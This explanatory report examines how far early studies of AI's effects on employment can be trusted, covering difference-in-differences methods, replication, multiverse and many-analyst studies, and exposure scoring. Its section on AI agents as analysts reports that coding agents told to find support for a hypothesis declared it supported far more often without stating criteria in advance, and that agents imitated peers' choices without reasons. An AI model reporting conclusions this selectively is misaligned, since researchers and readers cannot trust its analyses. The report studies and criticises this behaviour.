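# How much to trust early studies of AI's effects on jobs

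## What the early studies claim and what it means for a claim to hold up

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other material in response to instructions. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since 2023, economists have published early studies of how much more people produce with these tools, whether employers hire fewer people as a result, and which workers are affected first. Three claims have come out of this research, and they are harder to reconcile than their headlines suggest.

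One claim is that people produce more when they use AI on a defined task. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that give an AI tool to some workers and not others. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this literature, puts the gains at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments, where people do their ordinary jobs. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and most tested OpenAI's GPT models or products built on them. A gain on a task also does not determine what happens to jobs. An employer whose staff write reports in half the time can cut staff or sell more reports, depending largely on how many more reports customers want.

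Another claim is that young people's job prospects are worsening in occupations exposed to AI. An occupation's exposure score measures how far its tasks could be, or are being, done with AI, not how many jobs have been lost. The best-known evidence is the Stanford payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the American payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. These findings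 can all be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed.

The remaining claim is that AI has had no visible effect on total employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady since ChatGPT's release. The lab's analysis of October 2026 still found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Stanford study also reports no visible effect on the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so a large fall in one part of that age group barely changes the total.

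However, Irwin and Brown (*1m+ missing jobs*, 2026) reported an estimate by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. The groups say higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring could also explain the gap. Their method cannot separate these causes from AI because it only compares white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend.

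### Why the claims are provisional

Most of the employment studies measure changes from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Charts of the Stanford data, such as those from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, set each group's employment to 100 in that month. The date is convenient but somewhat arbitrary, because employers took time to put ChatGPT to use. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which workplace use was widespread enough to have a detectable effect on graduates. If they are right, much of the data economists have analysed so far comes from years when there was little effect to detect.

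The record is short, even counted from the release. The latest Stanford figures run to June 2026, 43 months after the release, and some of the large annual surveys lag well behind that. Researchers cannot easily tell a lasting shift from a slow recovery after the pandemic with so few years of data.

Many of the studies are also working papers, which economists circulate for comment before a journal accepts them. The series in which Fairlie and Wu published carries a notice that its papers "may be revised, are not definitive". The Stanford authors, for example, have revised their study twice since August 2025. In the latest revision they changed the measure behind their headline number, so the first and newest figures are not directly comparable.

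AI systems are also changing quickly. According to the Stanford paper, they solved 4.4% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. An experiment with a 2023 model may have measured that model's effects accurately and still be a poor guide to the effects of later models. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026) makes the same point about the labour market as a whole, where AI's effects may change as the technology does.

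### How the comparison works

The employment studies mostly rest on one piece of arithmetic. The table below gives invented employment figures for workers aged 22 to 25, with each group set to 100 in November 2022.

| November of each year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 98 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 92 |
| Less exposed occupations | 96 | 98 | 100 | 102 | 103 | 105 |
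| Difference | +2 | +1 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −13 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the more exposed group lost 8 points. That drop alone is little evidence about AI, since a weak economy could have cut hiring everywhere. The analyst therefore compares it with the change in the less exposed group, which gained 5 points over the same years. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −8 − 5 = −13 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally. The gap can also be expressed as a percentage. The more exposed group ended at 92, about 12% below the 105 it would have reached had it kept pace with the other group. The 19% in the Stanford payroll study is a percentage gap of this kind.

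The subtraction measures an effect of AI only if the more exposed group would also have gained 5 points without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and it has to be justified because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The result is also relative, so the gap would still be −13 if the exposed occupations had not grown at all and the others had grown by 13. People also move between the rows. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a care assistant lowers the first row and raises the second, so the gap counts that person twice.

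An event study repeats the subtraction for every period before and after the event, and the bottom row of the table is a small event study. According to *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022), the estimates for earlier periods should equal zero if the trends are parallel. Here they do not, because before ChatGPT existed the exposed group was already falling by a point a year relative to the other group. This is a pre-trend, a difference in trend between the groups that began before the event under study. If it had continued, the gap would have reached −3 by 2025 without any effect from AI, leaving 10 of the 13 points to explain. The Stanford payroll data contain a real pre-trend, around the COVID-19 pandemic, and how to treat it is one of the main disputes about that study.

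Checking the periods before the event is useful but can mislead. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) describes how, when groups adopt a technology at different dates and respond to it differently, the usual regression can produce non-zero estimates for those periods even though the trends were parallel. Flat estimates don't prove that the event caused the later change either, because some other cause may have started at about the same time.

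A confounder is a cause other than AI that is linked to AI exposure and could produce the same pattern in employment. Interest rates are the obvious candidate, because American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If exposed occupations are concentrated in firms that depend on cheap borrowing, hiring in those occupations would have fallen even without AI. Analysts control for this by, in effect, comparing more and less exposed occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates. This method works only for confounders that analysts have identified and can measure.

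Estimates also vary by chance, because most come from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. Analysts therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For example, the Stanford researchers compared their payroll result with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed by 2.2 percentage points less favourably than in the least exposed fifth, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1.

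That interval includes zero, so this is a null result, meaning the survey cannot distinguish the gap from no gap. But the interval also includes a gap of 5 points, so reporting the finding as "no effect" would overstate it. The payroll figure for a comparable period, −13.2 points, is far outside the interval. Chance variation in the survey's sample is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement, and the two sources probably differ in whom they cover or how they count. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in the survey's population weights.

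A confidence interval accounts only for sampling noise. An analyst who picks a bad comparison group can get a wrong answer with a very narrow interval around it.

### Four tests of a finding

A finding can hold up in one respect and fail in another, and researchers who study the reliability of science have names for these differences. In SCORE, the largest recent effort to test that reliability, 865 researchers retested claims from social and behavioural science papers of 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results.

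A result is **reproducible** if the same data and the same analysis give the same number. Of the 143 papers that SCORE's teams tried to reproduce, 74% came out approximately as published and only 54% precisely. Where authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 91% and 77%. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 articles from leading journals that require such sharing. For studies of AI and jobs, the difficulty is getting access to the data. Anyone can download the government survey that Fairlie and Wu used, but ADP's records are private. Chandar (2025), one of the Stanford authors, has himself argued in *AI and Labor Markets* for high-quality public data that researchers could use without an industry partnership.

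**Robustness.** A result is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar number. Analysts have to decide which workers to include, how to score exposure and what to control for, and there is often more than one defensible choice. When SCORE gave each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% produced an estimate within a narrow range of the original. Brodeur and colleagues found that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction when reanalyzed. Economists can test robustness systematically by running all defensible specifications (a multiverse analysis) or by giving the data to many teams (a many-analyst study). In the Stanford payroll study, some results were more robust than others. After the researchers improved how they link ADP's occupation codes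 to outside data such as the exposure scores, and began to fill in missing codes, the raw decline among young exposed workers looked much the same, but the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of specification.

**Replication** requires new data to give a similar number. SCORE's teams tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% succeeded by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The effects were less than half as large as in the originals. This criterion suits labour markets poorly. The decline among young exposed workers fails it in the American Community Survey figures above, though the estimate points in the same direction as the payroll result and the survey covers a shorter period. Researchers also can't get wholly new data on the American labour market after 2022, as a laboratory can by recruiting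 fresh volunteers, because every survey or tax file records the same events.

A result generalises if it holds in other places and at other times. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) treats this as a kind of replication that uses data from a different population. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) separates generalisation from replication, which is useful here because the two kinds of failure mean different things. If a second American data set showed no decline, that would cast doubt on the first, but a null result from Denmark, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects smaller than 1%, may only mean that Danish employers behave differently.

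The success rates above come from published papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Nobody has a comparable rate for working papers on AI, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be higher.

None of the four tests establishes that AI is the cause. If remote work, rather than AI, had made employers reluctant to train beginners in desk jobs, the decline among young exposed workers would still reappear when somebody reran the code. It would also hold in every specification that left out remote work, appear in tax records as well as payrolls, and show up in France as it does in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, and describe their facts as early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. The experiments on workers' output do show cause, because they assign the tool at random, but the effect may be confined to the task and model tested.

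Chandar also separates these two doubts about the payroll evidence, and considers whether the effect is causal more important than whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the economy. He would like to see an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms, so that researchers could compare hiring at firms that got the discount with hiring at those that did not. Ideally, the experiment would have begun in the technology's early days and run for months or years.

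## How multiverse and many-analyst studies work

Most evidence about AI and jobs comes from existing records, not from experiments like the one Chandar proposes, and economists have to clean, group and compare those records to get an estimate. Methodologists use the term "fork" for a point where two or more choices are defensible. A specification is one complete set of choices, from data cleaning to statistical test. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the subject, Short and colleagues (2026) point out that the choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. Two careful economists can therefore choose differently, and someone who reads only one of their papers can't tell whether the other's choices would have changed the result.

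The two main ways to test how much a result depends on researchers' choices are to run and report every defensible specification (a multiverse analysis) or to give the same data to many independent teams (a many-analyst study). A multiverse analysis covers more combinations of choices, but only choices that the researchers running it think of. A many-analyst study shows what researchers choose on their own, but it takes much more work.

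### Running every defensible specification

Suppose an economist asks whether employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, and has to make five choices about how to do the analysis. The options below are invented.

| Fork | Options | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Three published scores | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | Most exposed fifth against least exposed fifth; or the full range of scores | 2 | 6 |
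| Controls | None; sensitivity to interest rates; remote work; both | 4 | 24 |
| Starting point | November 2022; or the average of the 12 months before it | 2 | 48 |
| Technology firms | Keep them; or leave them out | 2 | 96 |

Each option can be combined with any option from the other rows, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications. Adding another choice with two options would double the total to 192.

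Before running the specifications, the economist drops options that would give a misleading answer. One is a fifth control, the change in each occupation's wages since 2022, which would bring the total to 120 specifications. AI may itself have lowered those wages, and comparing only occupations with similar wage changes would then remove part of the effect the economist wants to measure. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) keep a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and is not redundant with another.

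Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, used two earlier psychology studies as their example. Those studies had reported that women's religiosity changes with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Analyzing the first study meant choosing which days count as fertile (five options), how to estimate the next period (two), who counts as single (three), and how to apply two rules for excluding participants (three and two). Of the 180 possible combinations, 60 were inconsistent because they used a woman's calculated cycle length for one step and her own report of it for another, which left 120.

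The original analysis had a p-value of 0.012. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only 7 of the 120 specifications (6%) were significant, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce on average. In the second, larger study, 88 of 210 (42%) were significant.

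The same exercise showed that the second study's results on social attitudes depended heavily on one ambiguous answer in the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. In that study, which also asked about politics, fertility had a significant effect on social attitudes in nearly every specification that counted these women as single, and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have cut the first study's 120 specifications to 40. Committing to one specification in advance, as many journals encourage, stops researchers from picking the result they like, but it would not have helped much here because the result would still have been only one of 120 possible results.

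Steegen and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for calling a multiverse robust. Simonsohn and colleagues added a test and a plot called the specification curve. The plot shows all the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked below it, so readers can see which choices go with high or low estimates.

Their main example is a 2014 paper which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics published four replies in the same journal, each arguing for a different specification. Simonsohn and colleagues instead combined the options for five choices in the analysis, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, into 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more deaths for a storm with a feminine name. The effect had the predicted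 direction in 1,704 specifications but was statistically significant in only 37.

All 1,728 specifications use the same storms, so if chance pushes one estimate up, it tends to push the others up too. The agreement of 1,704 of them on direction is therefore weaker evidence than 1,704 independent results would be. To allow for this, the researchers ran a permutation test. They shuffled the names among the storms at random and left everything else alone, so any link between names and deaths in the shuffled data had to be an accident. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and repeated the whole procedure 500 times. The real data had produced 37 significant specifications. At least that many were significant in 425 of the 500 rounds, which gives a joint p-value of 425/500 = 0.85. In about one round in six, the shuffled data also matched the real data's agreement on direction.

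The main result of a second study held up better. Economists had sent employers fictitious résumés, some with distinctively Black names. Those résumés got fewer calls in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. Fewer than one shuffle in 500 produced results as strong. The study's further claim, that Black applicants gain less from a better résumé, was harder to judge because the result depended on another analytic choice, which joint test to use. Simonsohn and colleagues got a joint p-value of 0.03 when they tested the median estimate and 0.16 when they counted significant results.

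Shuffling makes sense for hurricanes because any storm could have received any name. It makes less sense for AI exposure because an occupation's score depends on its tasks, so programmers could not have received the roofers' score. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the existing data to work out what the curve would look like if there were no effect. Both tests show only whether a pattern is too strong to be chance, and a confounder such as interest rates could produce a pattern that easily passes.

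### Giving the same data to many teams

In the best-known many-analyst study, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*).

Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from many countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, reports that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers catalogued 166 analytical decisions, but these explain little of the variation. In a sample of 20 teams, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the 15 most influential decisions accounted for about 2% of the variation among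 the estimates within a team. The teams' written conclusions were also only loosely related to their test results, as the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained about a third of the variation in what teams concluded.

In the largest of these studies, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market. They called the spread of estimates across teams the nonstandard error. A standard error, by contrast, measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the two were about the same size. If that holds elsewhere, a published confidence interval leaves out a large part of the uncertainty. The Menkveld study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

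None of these studies could show much about which part of the work makes analysts disagree. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) designed *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* to find out. They recruited 146 teams with experience in applied microeconomics. Each team estimated how much an American immigration programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), changed the probability that eligible people worked full-time, a question close to the ones economists ask about AI. The data came from the American Community Survey, the household survey that the Stanford researchers compared with their payroll figures.

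Each team did the analysis three times, with tighter instructions each time. In the first task, each team chose its own method. In the second, the organisers defined the affected group and the comparison group. In the third, they also supplied a cleaned data set. The table shows the results, with effects in percentage points.

| Task | Newly fixed by the organisers | Median effect | Middle half of effects | Middle half of sample sizes |
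|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and data source only | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.1 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| 2 | Groups to compare | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| 3 | Cleaned data | 5.0 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

In the first task, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.7 points, but the median team reported a standard error of only 0.7 points. Specifying the groups did not narrow this range, partly because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. Supplying cleaned data reduced it to 2.7 points. When Huntington-Klein and Portner gave more weight to precise estimates, the ranges for the three tasks were 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 points. They conclude that data cleaning is a major source of disagreement. It includes decisions that papers rarely discuss, such as how to treat missing answers and whom to count as eligible.

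This evidence is only suggestive. The fall in the overall variance was not statistically significant, because a few teams reported extreme estimates even in the last task, from −81 to +65 points. The organisers also relied on teams' questionnaire answers without checking them against their code. Neither peer review nor the researchers' experience made a detectable difference. The typical estimate also rose, from about 3 points to 5, which is arguably more important than the narrower spread. A reader who saw only the last task would conclude that the effect was larger and be more confident in it.

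Research on AI and jobs involves a lot of this kind of data cleaning. The Stanford team's work on ADP's occupation codes is one example, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

### Objections to these methods

The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl argued in 2021 that many-analyst studies exaggerate disagreement because they ask vague questions. If one team estimates a policy's effect on everyone and another estimates its effect on a particular group, their answers can differ and both be right. Huntington-Klein and Portner included their second task partly to test this idea. Defining the groups brought the sample sizes much closer together, as Auspurg and Brüderl would expect, but not the estimates. Bertran and colleagues used AI systems as the analysts and specified the exact quantity to estimate, but the results still differed in size and sometimes in direction. So vague questions account for only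 part of the disagreement, though they may account for a large part of it in research on AI and jobs, where some studies of young people measure employment in occupations exposed to AI and others measure unemployment.

The psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that researchers running multiverse studies too often treat specifications as interchangeable when some are better than others, and that a large number of poor ones can hide a real effect or make a false one look robust. In the invented example, 48 of the 96 specifications do not control for interest rates. If interest rates did reduce hiring in exposed occupations, those 48 are biased, and the share of all 96 that find a decline is weak evidence about AI's effect. An economist who believes interest rates had this effect should look only at the 48 that control for them.

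The inventors of both methods largely accept the point. Steegen and colleagues say the options need not be equally good, and that readers should argue about which to believe. Simonsohn and colleagues expect experts to disagree about which specifications are valid, and say that only better theory or training can settle such disputes. The curve can separate these disputes from those caused by arbitrary choices. The hurricane finding failed even among specifications close to the original, so nobody had to decide which critic was right.

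Neither method offers much protection against a bias that all the analysts share. A confounder that none of the 96 specifications accounts for would bias all of them, however closely they agreed. Shared opinions could have a similar effect. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration study and found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with their specifications and results, but the differences were small. In a comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues, the third of teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, against −0.001 for the neutral third. These differences could be measured only because the researchers held different views, so comparing results cannot reveal the influence of a view that everyone holds.

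### AI agents as analysts

These studies have become much cheaper now that AI agents can do the work. An agent is a program built on a language model that can plan a task, write and run code, and report the result without supervision. Gao and Xiao repeated the Menkveld design with 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American exchange-traded fund between 2015 and 2024, using about 7 billion rows of data. The exercise cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

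The agents disagreed too. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and one fork, whether to measure volume in dollars or in shares, accounted for 95% of the variation. Agents that used dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and those that used shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. This supports Auspurg and Brüderl, since both answers are correct and the question did not specify a measure. Other disagreements were harder to trace, because for three of the six hypotheses the most important fork explained only 14 to 21% of the variation.

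The agents' choice of measures also varied by model. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents running the Sonnet model chose one family of measures, and every agent running Opus chose another. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 counted shares, and the range of volume estimates shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who had used only those agents might have concluded the question had a clear answer.

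The agents then received written reviews from other agents. Many revised their work, and 42% changed a measure, but the spread of their estimates barely changed. In the last round, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the range of estimates fell by 80 to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, and the agents gave no analytical reason. Economists could likewise end up agreeing because they copied the exposure score and starting month of a well-known paper.

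Gao and Xiao concluded that one agent could list the possible analysis choices more efficiently than 150 agents could come across them by chance. They built a system in which one agent lists the options for a published paper, a second rejects invalid ones before anyone sees a result, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal. The agents proposed 1,857 options and rejected 281. The system combined only the most important of the remaining options, which produced 1,755 estimates. The median cost was $56 a paper.

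The system reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers. The direction of the published effect usually held up, but its statistical significance often did not. In one paper, 95% of the specifications agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also significant. The treatment in that paper applied to whole areas, but the standard errors were calculated as if smaller units within those areas were independent. Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15. Studies of AI exposure face the same problem because everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score. A data set with millions of workers may contain only a few hundred separate scores.

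Another of the ten papers had a pre-trend nearly as large as the published effect. Once the agents controlled for it, the effect shrank to between a quarter and a third of its published size, and only 10% of the specifications supported the paper's conclusion. When Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat the assessment, none of its specifications controlled for the trend, so 46% supported the conclusion and the paper looked much more robust than it was.

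A high share of supporting specifications can mislead in other ways. In another paper, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened. Gao and Xiao interpret their results cautiously. They did not pick the ten papers at random, and the OpenAI model agreed with their overall verdict on only six. Most of the other disagreements were about which significance test to use. The method seems most useful for finding the choices a result depends on. Five of the ten papers contained an explicit claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

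If many researchers rely on the same few models, their work might become more uniform. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by giving the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex produced 359, compared with 342 from 20 of the human teams. For most outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the humans'. The researchers conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse.

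That conclusion is a little generous to Codex. By the study's own measure, two typical Codex specifications shared 70% of their choices, while two typical human ones shared about 45%. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. Gao and Xiao found a similar gap. All 150 of their agents fitted a trend line through the data, and none tried a method based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had used. This may be partly because the agents were asked for an average change per year. Agents can run far more specifications than people, but they may still miss whole approaches that people would use.

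Alizadeh and colleagues found a more serious weakness in how the agents reached their conclusions. They told some agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The distribution of Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. In most of these runs, the agent had not stated in advance what would count as support. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%.

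Bertran and colleagues saw the same tendency in nearly 5,000 runs on three data sets, one of them from a trial of AI coding tools by the research group METR. They removed the runs that an AI auditor judged unsound, about a third. In the remaining runs, agents encouraged to look for support for the hypothesis still found it more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. A researcher could therefore run hundreds of defensible analyses cheaply and publish the most convenient one. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who uses AI analysts to report the full range of results and to publish the prompts along with the code and data.

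## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

The first choice in the invented example of 96 specifications was which exposure score to use. This choice is easy to overlook, but it determines which workers count as exposed and which form the comparison group. Economists build these scores by rating the tasks in each occupation or the abilities it requires, or by counting what people ask AI systems to do.

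### Rating tasks

Most studies of AI and employment rely on the same set of task ratings, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work of about a thousand occupations. A task is directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It is exposed with tools if that saving would require extra software built around the model, such as a program that searches a company's records. Any other task is unexposed.

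The standard score, known as beta, is the average across an occupation's tasks, with 1 point for a directly exposed task, half a point for a task exposed with tools and 0 for an unexposed task. The following example scores an invented occupation, a claims assistant at an insurance company.

| Tasks | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Draft letters; summarise claim files; explain policy terms | Directly exposed | 3 × 1 = 3 |
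| Search past claims; enter new claims; check invoices against records; schedule inspections | Exposed with tools | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Inspect damaged cars; photograph accident sites; collect keys and documents | Unexposed | 3 × 0 = 0 |

The ten tasks total 5 points, so the claims assistant scores 0.5. Counting only the directly exposed tasks would give 0.3, and giving full weight to the tasks that need tools would give 0.7. Across the whole economy, Eloundou and colleagues counted about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, but between 47 and 56% when they included tasks that need tools.

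Giving half weight to tasks that need tools is a convention. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), seven newer models rated the same tasks and put only 12 to 24% in the group that needs tools, compared with 41% in the original ratings. One version of the resulting index shows more exposure than the original if these tasks get no weight, and less if they get a weight of a quarter or more. Whether AI exposure seems to have grown since 2023 can therefore depend on the weight chosen.

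Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, or to predict when employers would adopt it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the ratings describe what a model from early 2023 could do with tasks in American jobs, and that people who reuse the ratings often omit these qualifications.

Average exposure scores for broad occupational groups range from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical work, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Employment studies often use only the order of the scores, sorting occupations into quintiles, five groups ranked from least to most exposed.

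### Abilities and chat logs

Felten, Raj and Seamans published an ability-based score in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how they asked 2,000 people recruited online whether each of ten applications of AI could be useful for each of 52 abilities in the government database. They used the answers to score 774 occupations, with the average set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An occupation with a score of 1 is well above average, but the score doesn't measure what share of the work AI could do. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.74 between this score and the task ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

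Chat logs record what people use AI for, rather than what somebody thinks it could do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches each conversation with the company's Claude models to the closest task in the government database, then calculates each occupation's share of all conversations. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. Microsoft's equivalent uses about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024 to score how applicable AI is to each occupation, from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) weights the task ratings by actual use. Tasks rated as directly exposed account for 68% of Claude use and those rated as unexposed for 3%, so the 2023 ratings were a fair guide to what people would use a chatbot for.

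Matching conversations to tasks also introduces errors. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of American workers about their use of AI. They found that studies based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities. For example, more than 15% of OpenAI's chats count as editing written materials, a task that belongs to occupations employing 1.6% of workers.

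### Changing the rater

The most widely used version of the task ratings came from GPT-4, so economists have begun to ask whether another model would produce different ratings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave newer models the same instructions and tasks, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the comparison covered GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51%. Economists are among the occupations whose scores differ most between models. Their exposure was 10% using GPT-4, just over 50% using GPT-5 and 80% using Claude, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*

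Improvements in AI can explain at most part of why newer models give higher ratings. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low, which suggests the models interpreted the question differently. GPT-4's ratings also came closest to measured AI use, even though it was the oldest of the four models.

Yin, Vu and Persico then used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on employment. Depending on the rater, the estimate for individual workers varied in size by a factor of 2.4, and the estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to positive but not statistically significant. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), overstates the positive result by describing it as a prediction of employment gains.

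*Nine Raters, One Index*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, is the most thorough test of this problem. Nine models (three from Google, five from OpenAI, and GLM 5.2) rated each of 44 general work activities, such as solving problems or writing long documents, in each of 25 British occupational groups. The models gave a probability for each level of exposure instead of choosing one, and a time saving of 25% counted as exposure. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important each activity was to workers in a national skills survey, whose latest round covered 5,784 workers.

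The models largely agreed about which combinations were more exposed, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Both results can be true because a small shift in every score can move many jobs across a fixed threshold. If one model scores three jobs at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.48, and another scores them at 0.42, 0.52 and 0.60, the order is the same, but the first puts none above 0.5 and the second puts two. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found much the same with three models and a different index covering 894 occupations. Changing the model changed the level of exposure but not its broad relationship with other exposure measures.

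Any claim that a certain percentage of jobs is "highly exposed" is weak, even if the ranking behind it is sound. When Henseke and colleagues tightened their definition of exposure to require a time saving of 50% rather than 25%, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking hardly changed.

Northwestern's summary is less reassuring about rankings, and quotes Yin as saying that the rankings from her four models "barely correlate". The format of the question may explain part of the difference. Yin and her co-authors used the original instructions, which call for a single category. When Henseke and colleagues tried those instructions, the ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's probability-based ratings. Yin's team also compared 705 detailed occupations, which leave more room for disagreement than 25 broad groups.

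Using several models helps, provided they include different versions from the same company. Ratings changed about as much between versions of Google's Gemini as between companies, so a panel with one current model from each company would understate the disagreement between ratings. Averaging the ratings of all nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, where 1 means that another set of similar raters would produce the same ranking.

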